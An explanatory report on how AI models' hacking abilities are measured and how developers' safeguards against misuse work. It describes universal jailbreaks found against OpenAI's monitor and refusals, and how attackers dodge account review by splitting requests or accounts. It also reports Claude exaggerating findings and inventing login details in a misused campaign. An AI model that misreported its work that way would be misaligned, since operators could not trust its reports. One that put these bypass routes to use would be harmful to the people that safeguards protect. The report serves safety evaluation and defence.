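Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two scores probably measure different things. The 100% is based on the best of five attempts. OpenAI describes the results on the new set as rates of code execution, and since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, that score is presumably an average over repeated attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. If it always exploited the same eight vulnerabilities and never the other twelve, its best-of-five score would be only 40%. Memory could therefore explain a small part of the drop or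 most of it, and the newer flaws may also be harder.

The gap between the two models on the new set is easier to interpret, because both faced the same recent flaws. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's, and memory is unlikely to explain the difference. Although the benchmark covers known flaws, Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, which is some evidence that it can find new flaws.

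### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's case for rating Astra as Critical also relied on tests in which its experts watched the model attack current software. They gave it a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened, and asked it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts were allowed to step in for safety but not to offer ideas or steer the research.

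Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. Astra took up to 12 hours to find several flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These tests remove some of the main doubts about CTF results. Nobody had planted a flaw, and there was no guarantee that a usable one existed. Astra also had to overcome protections that specialists had spent years improving. But OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system, and doesn't give a success rate over repeated runs, so we can't tell how often Astra would succeed.

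The definition of Critical refers to zero-days in "many" hardened systems, so two targets alone can't show that Astra meets it. The rest of the argument depends on the fresh vulnerabilities, outside testing and OpenAI's judgement. Together these seem enough for a precautionary decision about safeguards, but they are less convincing as an estimate of how many important systems Astra could compromise. OpenAI also notes that the benchmark scores reflect special access for security work, which the default version doesn't give.

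### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a way to test discovery on many more targets, including databases, phones and routers. Irregular sets the starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a flag that the model can recover only by achieving the goal. It doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. Scoring is as objective as in a CTF challenge, but a solution isn't guaranteed to exist.

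Without a planned solution, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the software's complexity, its protections and how closely researchers have already examined it. Irregular reported these results for the two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
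| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The difficulty labels are less reliable than this comparison, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Solving a Hard challenge is therefore not necessarily more impressive than solving a Medium one.

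The zero at the Elite level suggests a limit, but seven challenges are too few to locate it precisely. A model with a one in three chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

Irregular's total of 86 for Astra combines zero-days with flaws that were already known, because some challenges use an older version of a program. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, in widely used software and mobile systems. One was in a browser's engine, but Irregular had switched off a layer of protection around that engine, so an attacker would have needed another exploit to take over an ordinary user's browser.

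OpenAI's experts saw Astra compromise a complete browser, while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The results may differ because Irregular tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of helper agents. The targets may also have differed, but neither organisation has published enough detail to check.

### How short tasks hide an improvement

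Irregular tested the same two models on its Atomic tasks, which are short exercises that each involve a single skill, and on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the test.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
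| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra's improvement over Sol looks modest in the Atomic results but much larger on FrontierCyber, where the share of solved challenges rose from 15% to 38%. On Atomic's tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Sol was already within 15 points of the maximum, which limited how much Astra could gain. These short tasks could not measure an ability that matters only on harder targets.

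The Atomic tasks had been informative for a while. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on the hard ones until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. CyScenarioBench was too hard to be informative at that time, since every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it.

### Kimi K3

Constrained and realistic tests also gave different impressions of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone could run it on their own machines. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

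| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Vulnerabilities on which the model ran code of its choosing | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June, but it was still far behind the leading American models. K3 earned its 32% on ExploitBench entirely from intermediate steps and never completed an exploit. Graded scores like this are easy to misread, and a reader could take 32% to mean that K3 had broken a third of the targets.

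K3 nevertheless completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, in one of ten attempts. This doesn't require the kind of exploit needed against V8. Poor results on hardened software therefore don't show that a model is harmless to organisations with weak security.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference in what an ordinary user could get from the models may be smaller than the difference in their scores, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

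Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. K3 did well on Atomic tasks and was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. On FrontierCyber it made some progress but had no verified successes. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to a lack of security knowledge than to difficulty staying on course through a long attack and recovering from setbacks.

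### Disclosure, secrecy and self-reporting

A CTF organiser can publish a solution after the contest, but an evaluator whose model finds a zero-day in a popular database has to warn the maintainers first and withhold the details while users are still exposed. OpenAI and Irregular both say they are reporting their models' discoveries this way. Disclosure takes time and expert work, and the workload grows with the number of flaws a model finds.

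Disclosing a flaw also turns its challenge into a test of exploiting a known vulnerability, and later models may have had access to the answer. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated version of FrontierCyber and at the same time. It warns against comparing a June run with a September run even on an unchanged version, because the challenges could have become easier in between. This makes FrontierCyber a poor tool for tracking progress over several years.

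Secrecy makes the results hard to check. In OpenAI's browser test, the company's own experts realised only after the first success that some protections were missing. Outsiders who know only that the target was a "hardened" browser can't look for similar mistakes. Once the maintainers publish fixes, outsiders may be able to confirm that the flaws existed, but they can't check how many attempts failed or how closely the test matched ordinary use.

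Public benchmarks avoid much of this problem. Lee and Brumley released their code and test environments, and the two institutes could run ExploitBench on a model from another company within days. But publishing a benchmark also raises the risk of contamination. OpenAI's fresh set reduced that risk, but the set is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Developers also make choices that affect their own scores. OpenAI slightly changed how it scored ExploitBench, and says this raised its results a little. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws in browser engines, it judged the public scoring program inadequate and added an AI agent to check the cause of each crash. Both changes may well be improvements, but they make it harder to compare OpenAI's figures with anyone else's.

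A developer's interests could bias such a report in either direction. A high score helps market the model to security teams, while a Critical rating brings delays and expensive restrictions. Irregular's results are a useful check because another organisation designed the challenges, although it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

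## What is seen in actual attacks

If rising test scores are a useful warning, more attacks or new kinds of attack should eventually follow. In September 2026, observers still saw no matching rise in attacks. By the end of November, several governments were reporting one, although most of the attacks they described exploited old, simple weaknesses.

### From warning to attacks

In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint warning. They expected new models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

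The effect on defence was visible first. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Little had changed by November 3, when Britain's NCSC launched its annual review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

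Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, because the rise had begun two months before it. The earlier statement may have described total attacks, which can stay flat while AI-assisted attacks become more common if attackers switch from older tools. The agency may also have recognised some of the autumn's attacks only in retrospect.

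Other governments followed within days. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, and Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. On December 5 the FBI described "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, according to The Next Web's *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (2026).

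Most of these alerts concern what officials call "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses built for hacking, originally to let security teams test their own systems. The best known, ARTEX, appeared in August as free software that works with any large language model. Its developer later withdrew it, but copies still circulate, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

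It is hard to credit the rise to better models alone, because models had been improving for years and the rise began about a month after the release of a free harness. The same harness would probably have achieved little with the models of 2023, so the rise likely required both the harness and better models. A CTF score from a developer's own harness doesn't help predict when someone will publish a better harness for attackers.

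### Why nobody has a reliable count

After an intrusion, investigators can often reconstruct what happened on a machine, but not whether a person or a model chose each command. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls one of its cases unusual because the attackers had left their development framework on a device the company could examine. Sophos, which sells security products, thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any supplier can prove. That is plausible, but no one can count the attacks in which the use of AI stayed hidden.

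Some AI agents leave recognisable traces, and the FBI has told organisations what to look for. Such advice can raise the number of known AI-assisted attacks even if the actual number stays the same. For example, if attackers use AI in 100 intrusions every month, and investigators recognise 5% of them before an alert and 20% afterwards, the number of known cases rises from five to 20 a month. The FBI also warns that attackers may disguise the traces, which would lower the count.

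Official reporting is also incomplete. CISA would not say how many federal agencies had suffered such breaches (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), and the FBI named no victims in its December notice.

People can also blame AI for incidents when nobody has shown that it played a part. The FBI published its first ARTEX alert in mid-November, during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool, though many readers may have assumed a connection.

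Counting all breaches avoids having to identify which ones involved AI, but the totals don't show what caused a change. Greig cites incident response firms that told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. The range is wide, the firms' clients are not a random sample of victims, and the figures include attacks that didn't use AI.

A statistic from the telecoms company Verizon is even less direct. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That share could have risen without any increase in exploitation. For example, it would rise from 20% to 31% if 200 of 1,000 breaches began with an exploit one year and 200 of 645 the next.

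None of these sources gives a reliable figure for the rise in attacks. Still, several agencies independently dealt with such attacks, which is good evidence that AI agents now take part in real intrusions. The NCSC's description of a marked rise deserves more weight than any single company's figures.

### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted by Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, found that none of the weaknesses was new. The agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get, but attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. They combined agent harnesses with cheap, capable open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Some attacks took services offline. Others gave the attackers a foothold, from which agents or people continued the attack.

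CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) also states that neither the techniques nor the targeted vulnerabilities have changed. It describes the gain as greater speed and scale, with more organisations attacked and more routes tried against each. According to the FBI, some intruders went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Those are presumably the fast cases, and the figure doesn't show how long a typical intrusion takes.

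This is close to what the NCSC forecast in June. It expected that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI. Attacks of that general kind were under way within months.

The agencies also report that the harnesses help people with little skill. The FBI says such attackers can use them to run complex operations against several targets at once. This fits RAND's retest, in which an agent's users needed no meaningful hacking knowledge. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are still working out how to run the free tools. On Russian-language forums, some ask for tutors or offer to work unpaid to learn. Gray is watching for pay-per-use services that would remove this obstacle by running everything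 for the buyer.

The NCSC calls the agents' activity noisy and easy to detect, which helps defenders, though it warns that future harnesses may be designed to be stealthier. Irregular also found in its tests that models improved much more slowly at evading detection than at other skills. But the noise may not reflect a limit of the models, since an attacker who tries thousands of organisations at little cost has less reason to be careful with any one of them.

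### What easy targets imply for a hard test

To avoid saturation, evaluators keep making their tests harder, but attackers have no such reason to seek out hard targets. In a hypothetical example, any competent attacker could exploit a weakness in 2% of organisations, and a more skilled attacker could break into 3%.

| Attacker | Organisations tried per week | Share it can break into | Break-ins per week |
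|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Agent with the same skill | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| More skilled agent | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

Greater speed multiplies break-ins by 100, while greater skill increases them by only 50%. A CTF score would reflect only the gain in skill. The example doesn't account for the value of the targets, and the extra 1% might include the most important one, such as a bank or power station.

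A model can therefore become more useful to attackers without solving more challenges, if it gets cheaper or someone builds a better harness for it. A model that scores poorly on a hard test can also still succeed on a weakly defended network, as Kimi K3 did. The NCSC's remark about cheap open models suggests that attackers don't need the model with the highest score.

Difficult tests still matter, and the NCSC treated the Zero Energy result as a serious warning a week after it described these simpler attacks. The finding that attackers exploit nothing new may already have an exception. Greig writes that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used a harness called Cairn to breach several Asian universities and allegedly found a zero-day in the process. This is only one allegation, but it concerns the kind of ability that difficult tests measure.

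The attacks that agencies see are also a biased sample. An intruder who uses a zero-day and moves quietly is less likely to be counted than one who sets off alarms. Observed attacks can therefore show that easy weaknesses are enough for many attackers, without ruling out that others are using AI to exploit harder ones.

### Misuse that developers report

A developer that runs its own model can see the instructions an attacker gave the model, which a government investigator usually can't. But the developer sees only its own users, so it can't observe attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

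The best-known report of AI use in a real attack came from Anthropic in November 2025. The company said it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded against a few targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so its operators had to check its results.

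Anthropic has strong evidence that someone used Claude in attempted intrusions, because it could directly observe how its own model was used. Outside researchers questioned other parts of the account because the report gave no technical indicators that would have let other defenders look for the same intruders or confirm who they were. Some also doubted how much the AI had added, since the attackers relied largely on common tools and rarely succeeded.

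The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because an agent can carry out hundreds of routine steps while a person makes the few decisions the campaign depends on. The attacks of 2026 make it easier to believe Anthropic's general claim that agents can do much of the work in a real intrusion, but they don't confirm the company's percentage or its attribution.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk attackers now differ in "orchestration", meaning how well they organise the work, rather than in technical skill. This fits the spread of hacking harnesses, which do much of the organising for their users. But the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic's monitoring and investigators identified. It leaves out attackers who hid their purpose well or used another company's model, and they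 may differ from the banned users in the skills that Anthropic was comparing.

Reports from other technology companies suggest that well-resourced groups also use the new harnesses. Greig reports that Microsoft has evidence of prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX, and that Google saw Cairn used in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Such groups could already break into networks, so the harnesses probably save them time rather than give them new abilities.

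### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The NCSC has published arguments for both sides. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026), which the agency's chief technology officer for architecture published in September, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Attackers have a clear measure of success, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with a signal like that. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is already inside.

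Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker very little harm, but a defender acts on live systems, where a bad patch or an overly strict rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. In November, for example, the Canadian government found signs of AI agents and said that it might take some public services offline while it installed patches.

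Chismon argues that attacks suit automation because they give a clear signal of success. A flag provides the same kind of signal, so CTF challenges suit automated scoring. Part of the gap between models' measured abilities in attack and defence may therefore come from what is easy to measure.

In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". They own the systems and can install monitoring, fix weaknesses, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. In one British government project, an AI search of live government systems found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. The NCSC also says that established good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

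These arguments are compatible if they concern different kinds of defensive work. Finding a flaw in one's own code has a fairly clear measure of success, and a maintainer can test the repair before release. AI should help with this work about as much as it helps attackers, and the record number of patches suggests that it already does. Chismon's objections apply mainly to the later work of installing the patches and responding to intruders on systems in use.

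The number of patches overstates progress in defence, because a patch protects only those who install it. A company that installs updates 30 days after release is exposed for ten days if attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into a working exploit. If AI cuts that time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, however quickly the maintainer wrote the fix.

Real attackers can be about that fast. Sophos describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration exploit, though this doesn't prove that they used AI. The NCSC found that even state-linked intruders often relied on flaws whose patches the victim had been slow to install. A thousand new patches a month could make things worse for such victims before making them better, because each patch adds work for an IT team that is already behind.

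## What a high score calls for: further tests, safeguards and monitoring

If a model does badly on hacking tests, its developer can argue that the model is safe to release because it couldn't do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "inability" argument and offers a template for making it. If the model scores high, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to find out how far the ability extends and whether safeguards can keep people from misusing it.

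### Five steps from a score to a decision

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest check that could show the score was misleading, and to decide about access last.

| Step | Doubt it addresses | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the test on fresh tasks | Whether the model remembered published solutions | Whether the skill extends beyond small puzzles |
| 2. Use harder and more realistic tests | Whether the model can attack networks and real software | Whether the developer's own tests are sound |
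| 3. Bring in outside evaluators | Whether the developer's choices or mistakes shaped the result | What ordinary users could get from the model |
| 4. Test the safeguards separately | Whether people can get past them, and with how much effort | Whether attackers will find better ways later |
| 5. Decide who gets access to what | Whether the benefit to defenders justifies the remaining risk | Whether the decision was right, which only monitoring can show |

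Running a model on fresh CTF challenges takes little effort compared with building a new cyber range. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range. If the model's score drops sharply on the fresh challenges, the developer may not need the later steps yet.

Security precautions have to start before the last step, because a dangerous model is already a risk inside the company testing it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It still paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every agent running on the model, including during training and tests.

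When a new model scores lower on fresh tasks than on old ones, testing an older model can help show whether the new model memorized the old tasks or the fresh ones are harder. The older model's training must have ended before either set was published. Suppose the new model scores 90% on the old set and 60% on the fresh one, while the older model scores 40% and 38%. The fresh set is then only slightly harder, so memorization probably explains most of the new model's drop. If the older model had fallen from 40% to 15%, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

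Even a good score on fresh puzzles doesn't show what else a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a minimum level of ability, but that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. This is why further tests use cyber ranges and real software, where models that looked almost equal on short challenges have performed very differently.

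Outside evaluators can find abilities that the developer's own tests were not designed to show. OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI's experts used the model to find new bugs in real software, and saw it still making progress after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. OpenAI's three tests, which used planted or known flaws, could not have produced that evidence.

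However, these evaluators depend on developers for access, which is voluntary in the United States. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so the models that outsiders have tested may not be typical. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House settled a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. When CAISI's voluntary evaluations were first announced, Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards the agency would use.

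### Safeguards off for ability, on for risk

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 challenges with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. The first score measures ability, and the second is closer to what a customer could get from the product.

An evaluator who reported only the three would be relying on safeguards they hadn't tested. Someone might find a way around them, or steal the model and run it without them. The developer might also relax them later, after complaints from legitimate users. But reporting only the 80 would overstate what an ordinary customer can do on the day of release.

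Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and safety tests, which measure its propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic sums up safety tests with the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

Rerunning a CTF set with the safeguards on is a poor way to answer that question. Solving a practice challenge is often legitimate, so a refusal may be a mistake, and a model that helps a student with a puzzle may still refuse to help with a real attack. Testing safeguards requires requests that the developer's rules forbid and people who try hard to get them answered. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each.

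Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor that checks the model's conversations. They found six that worked on all six sample requests, or about one for every 229 hours of work. AISI then developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled testing groups succeeded faster, so the average is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would need.

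AISI's jailbreak had a pass@200 of 77.8%, meaning that it drew out forbidden content at least once in 200 attempts for 77.8% of the requests. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt would produce that result. Anyone relying on such a jailbreak would have to make many attempts, and each one would give the company a chance to notice.

Testers have also bypassed the safeguards of later models. AISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities and safeguards separately, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A British government summary from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that safeguards were improving but that testers could still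 bypass them in every system they had examined.

If skilled testers nearly always get past a model's safeguards eventually, it is more useful to measure how long a bypass takes, how likely the company is to notice, and how good the resulting help is than to ask whether a bypass is possible. The quality of the help matters because a jailbreak can make a model less competent as well as less careful.

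OpenAI combined the two kinds of test for Astra by checking whether cyber jailbreaks that people had already reported would let the model write exploits for the flaws in ExploitBench. None led to a qualifying exploit. Four private testing firms also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The results suggest that Astra is harder to misuse than earlier models, but the automated searches show that new jailbreaks could still be found.

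### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses several safeguards because any single one can fail. It introduced four layers of safeguards for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and had strengthened all of them by the time it released Astra in September.

| Layer | February 2026 | By the release of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines to help with harmful actions and gives limited answers on high-risk dual-use topics | More resistance to jailbreaks, and a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk |
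| Classifiers | A fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model decides whether they break the rules | Further classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it |
| Account-level review | Flags add up over time and can lead to expert review, a warning, restrictions or a ban | A wider view of what high-risk users do across conversations |
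| Vetted access | Logged-in users have advanced abilities by default, but frequent users of high-risk functions must verify their identity | Advanced security work begins with a small group of testers, then opens to vetted defenders |

The last row shows the biggest change of policy. In February, OpenAI gave people access and monitored for misuse, but with Astra it withheld the most sensitive functions until users had verified their identity.

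#### Refusals

OpenAI reports that, on its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers instructed to get past those earlier models, so they were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to make training data. The rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is less hostile. They also don't apply to the complete product, because the classifiers were off.

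An attacker can get past a 91.5% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI therefore also ran tests in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better on these tests than earlier models.

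#### Classifiers and the problem of false alarms

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its recall is the share of forbidden content that it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In February, on examples chosen to be difficult, OpenAI's slower monitor had these results:

| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
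| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three quarters of the responses it flagged were therefore acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to accept many false alarms to miss fewer real cases of misuse. Because precision depends on how rare misuse is, the figures would differ on everyday traffic, though they would not necessarily be better.

In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million conversations are malicious. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the alarms are correct. A company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people, but its staff might reach the dangerous conversations too late if they had to read every flagged one.

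Reviewing whole accounts instead of single conversations makes it much easier to tell attackers from ordinary users. With the same monitor, an attacker with 20 malicious conversations would collect about 18 flags, while an ordinary user with 20 conversations would have a 2% chance of collecting any. Account-level review also helps against people who retry a jailbreak hundreds of times.

Attackers can respond by spreading their work over many accounts or by splitting it into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI lists such splitting among the remaining risks, along with users who return under new identities, and describes the splitting as under-studied. For Astra, OpenAI assesses the risk of an operation as a whole, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden operation.

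Account review also struggles to distinguish professional penetration testers from criminals. Both make the same requests, so the classifier flags them equally quickly. Improving the classifier cannot fully solve this, because the difference is often whether the system's owner has given permission, which the conversation can't establish. This is the main argument for vetting people as well as their requests.

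#### How much the layers add up to

If trained refusals and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through both. But if the same attacks fool both, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Developers therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately, because multiplying their separate miss rates can understate how many attacks get through.

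### What the safeguards cost defenders

Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, partly to decide which flaws to fix first. Safeguards that block these exploits for attackers also block them for defenders.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed such tasks under the default safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted defenders.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted | Astra, default | Astra, vetted |
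|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack exercises | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is far more capable than its predecessor, but defenders without vetted access can barely use it to write proof-of-concept exploits. With vetted access, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching vulnerabilities. In a separate test of broader cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with vetted access under Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the remaining safeguards work.

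The checks can also affect people outside security teams. OpenAI warned before the release that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the checks to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately wants.

The strongest case for vetted access is that it lets a company block almost everyone from a dangerous function while keeping it available to the people who need it most. A large bank's security team can apply and wait for approval, but the arrangement suits small defenders less well. Someone who tests the town library's website once a year, or maintains a free program in the evenings, may never apply, even though attackers target such systems too. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by opening the programme to individuals as well as organisations.

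Vetting also makes approved accounts worth stealing. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and keeps monitoring them after approval. It acknowledged in February that some bad actors might still pass the checks. An attacker with a stolen or fraudulent vetted account would start with the 92% in the table instead of the 2.4%, so one vetting mistake can undo much of the other layers' protection.

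### Anthropic's restrictions and pause

Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after announcing that the model's ability to find serious software flaws made it too dangerous to release publicly. This was stricter than OpenAI's choice to offer Astra to the public with its most sensitive functions blocked.

Restricting access to a whole model is simpler to enforce than filtering, since strangers can't jailbreak a system they can't reach. But it also prevents people from using the model for translation, medicine and everything else unrelated to hacking. The choice between restriction and filtering depends largely on how much the developer trusts its filters.

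In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its own safeguards were not reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Further capability tests could not end the pause, since the models' ability is no longer in doubt.

Holding a model back gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. How much time depends on how quickly other developers catch up. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's CTF tasks within weeks. Models with downloadable weights take longer to catch up. AISI found in 2026 that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten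 months.

A delay of several months can still be valuable if defenders use it to find flaws and get patches installed before the delay ends. Restricted access therefore works best when the people who have access are repairing widely used software.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot, which also developed Kimi K3, could not rely on most of these safeguards for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the weights. Instead, it tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

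The new model gained 48 percentage points over the old one with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. This is probably because much of hacking consists of reading code, finding mistakes and keeping track of a long task, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Removing those skills would ruin the model for most customers.

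Repeated attempts may also make up for the loss. If the filtered model had an 81% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt, it would solve a challenge within two attempts 96% of the time. Repeated attempts would help much less if the filtering removed knowledge that certain attacks require.

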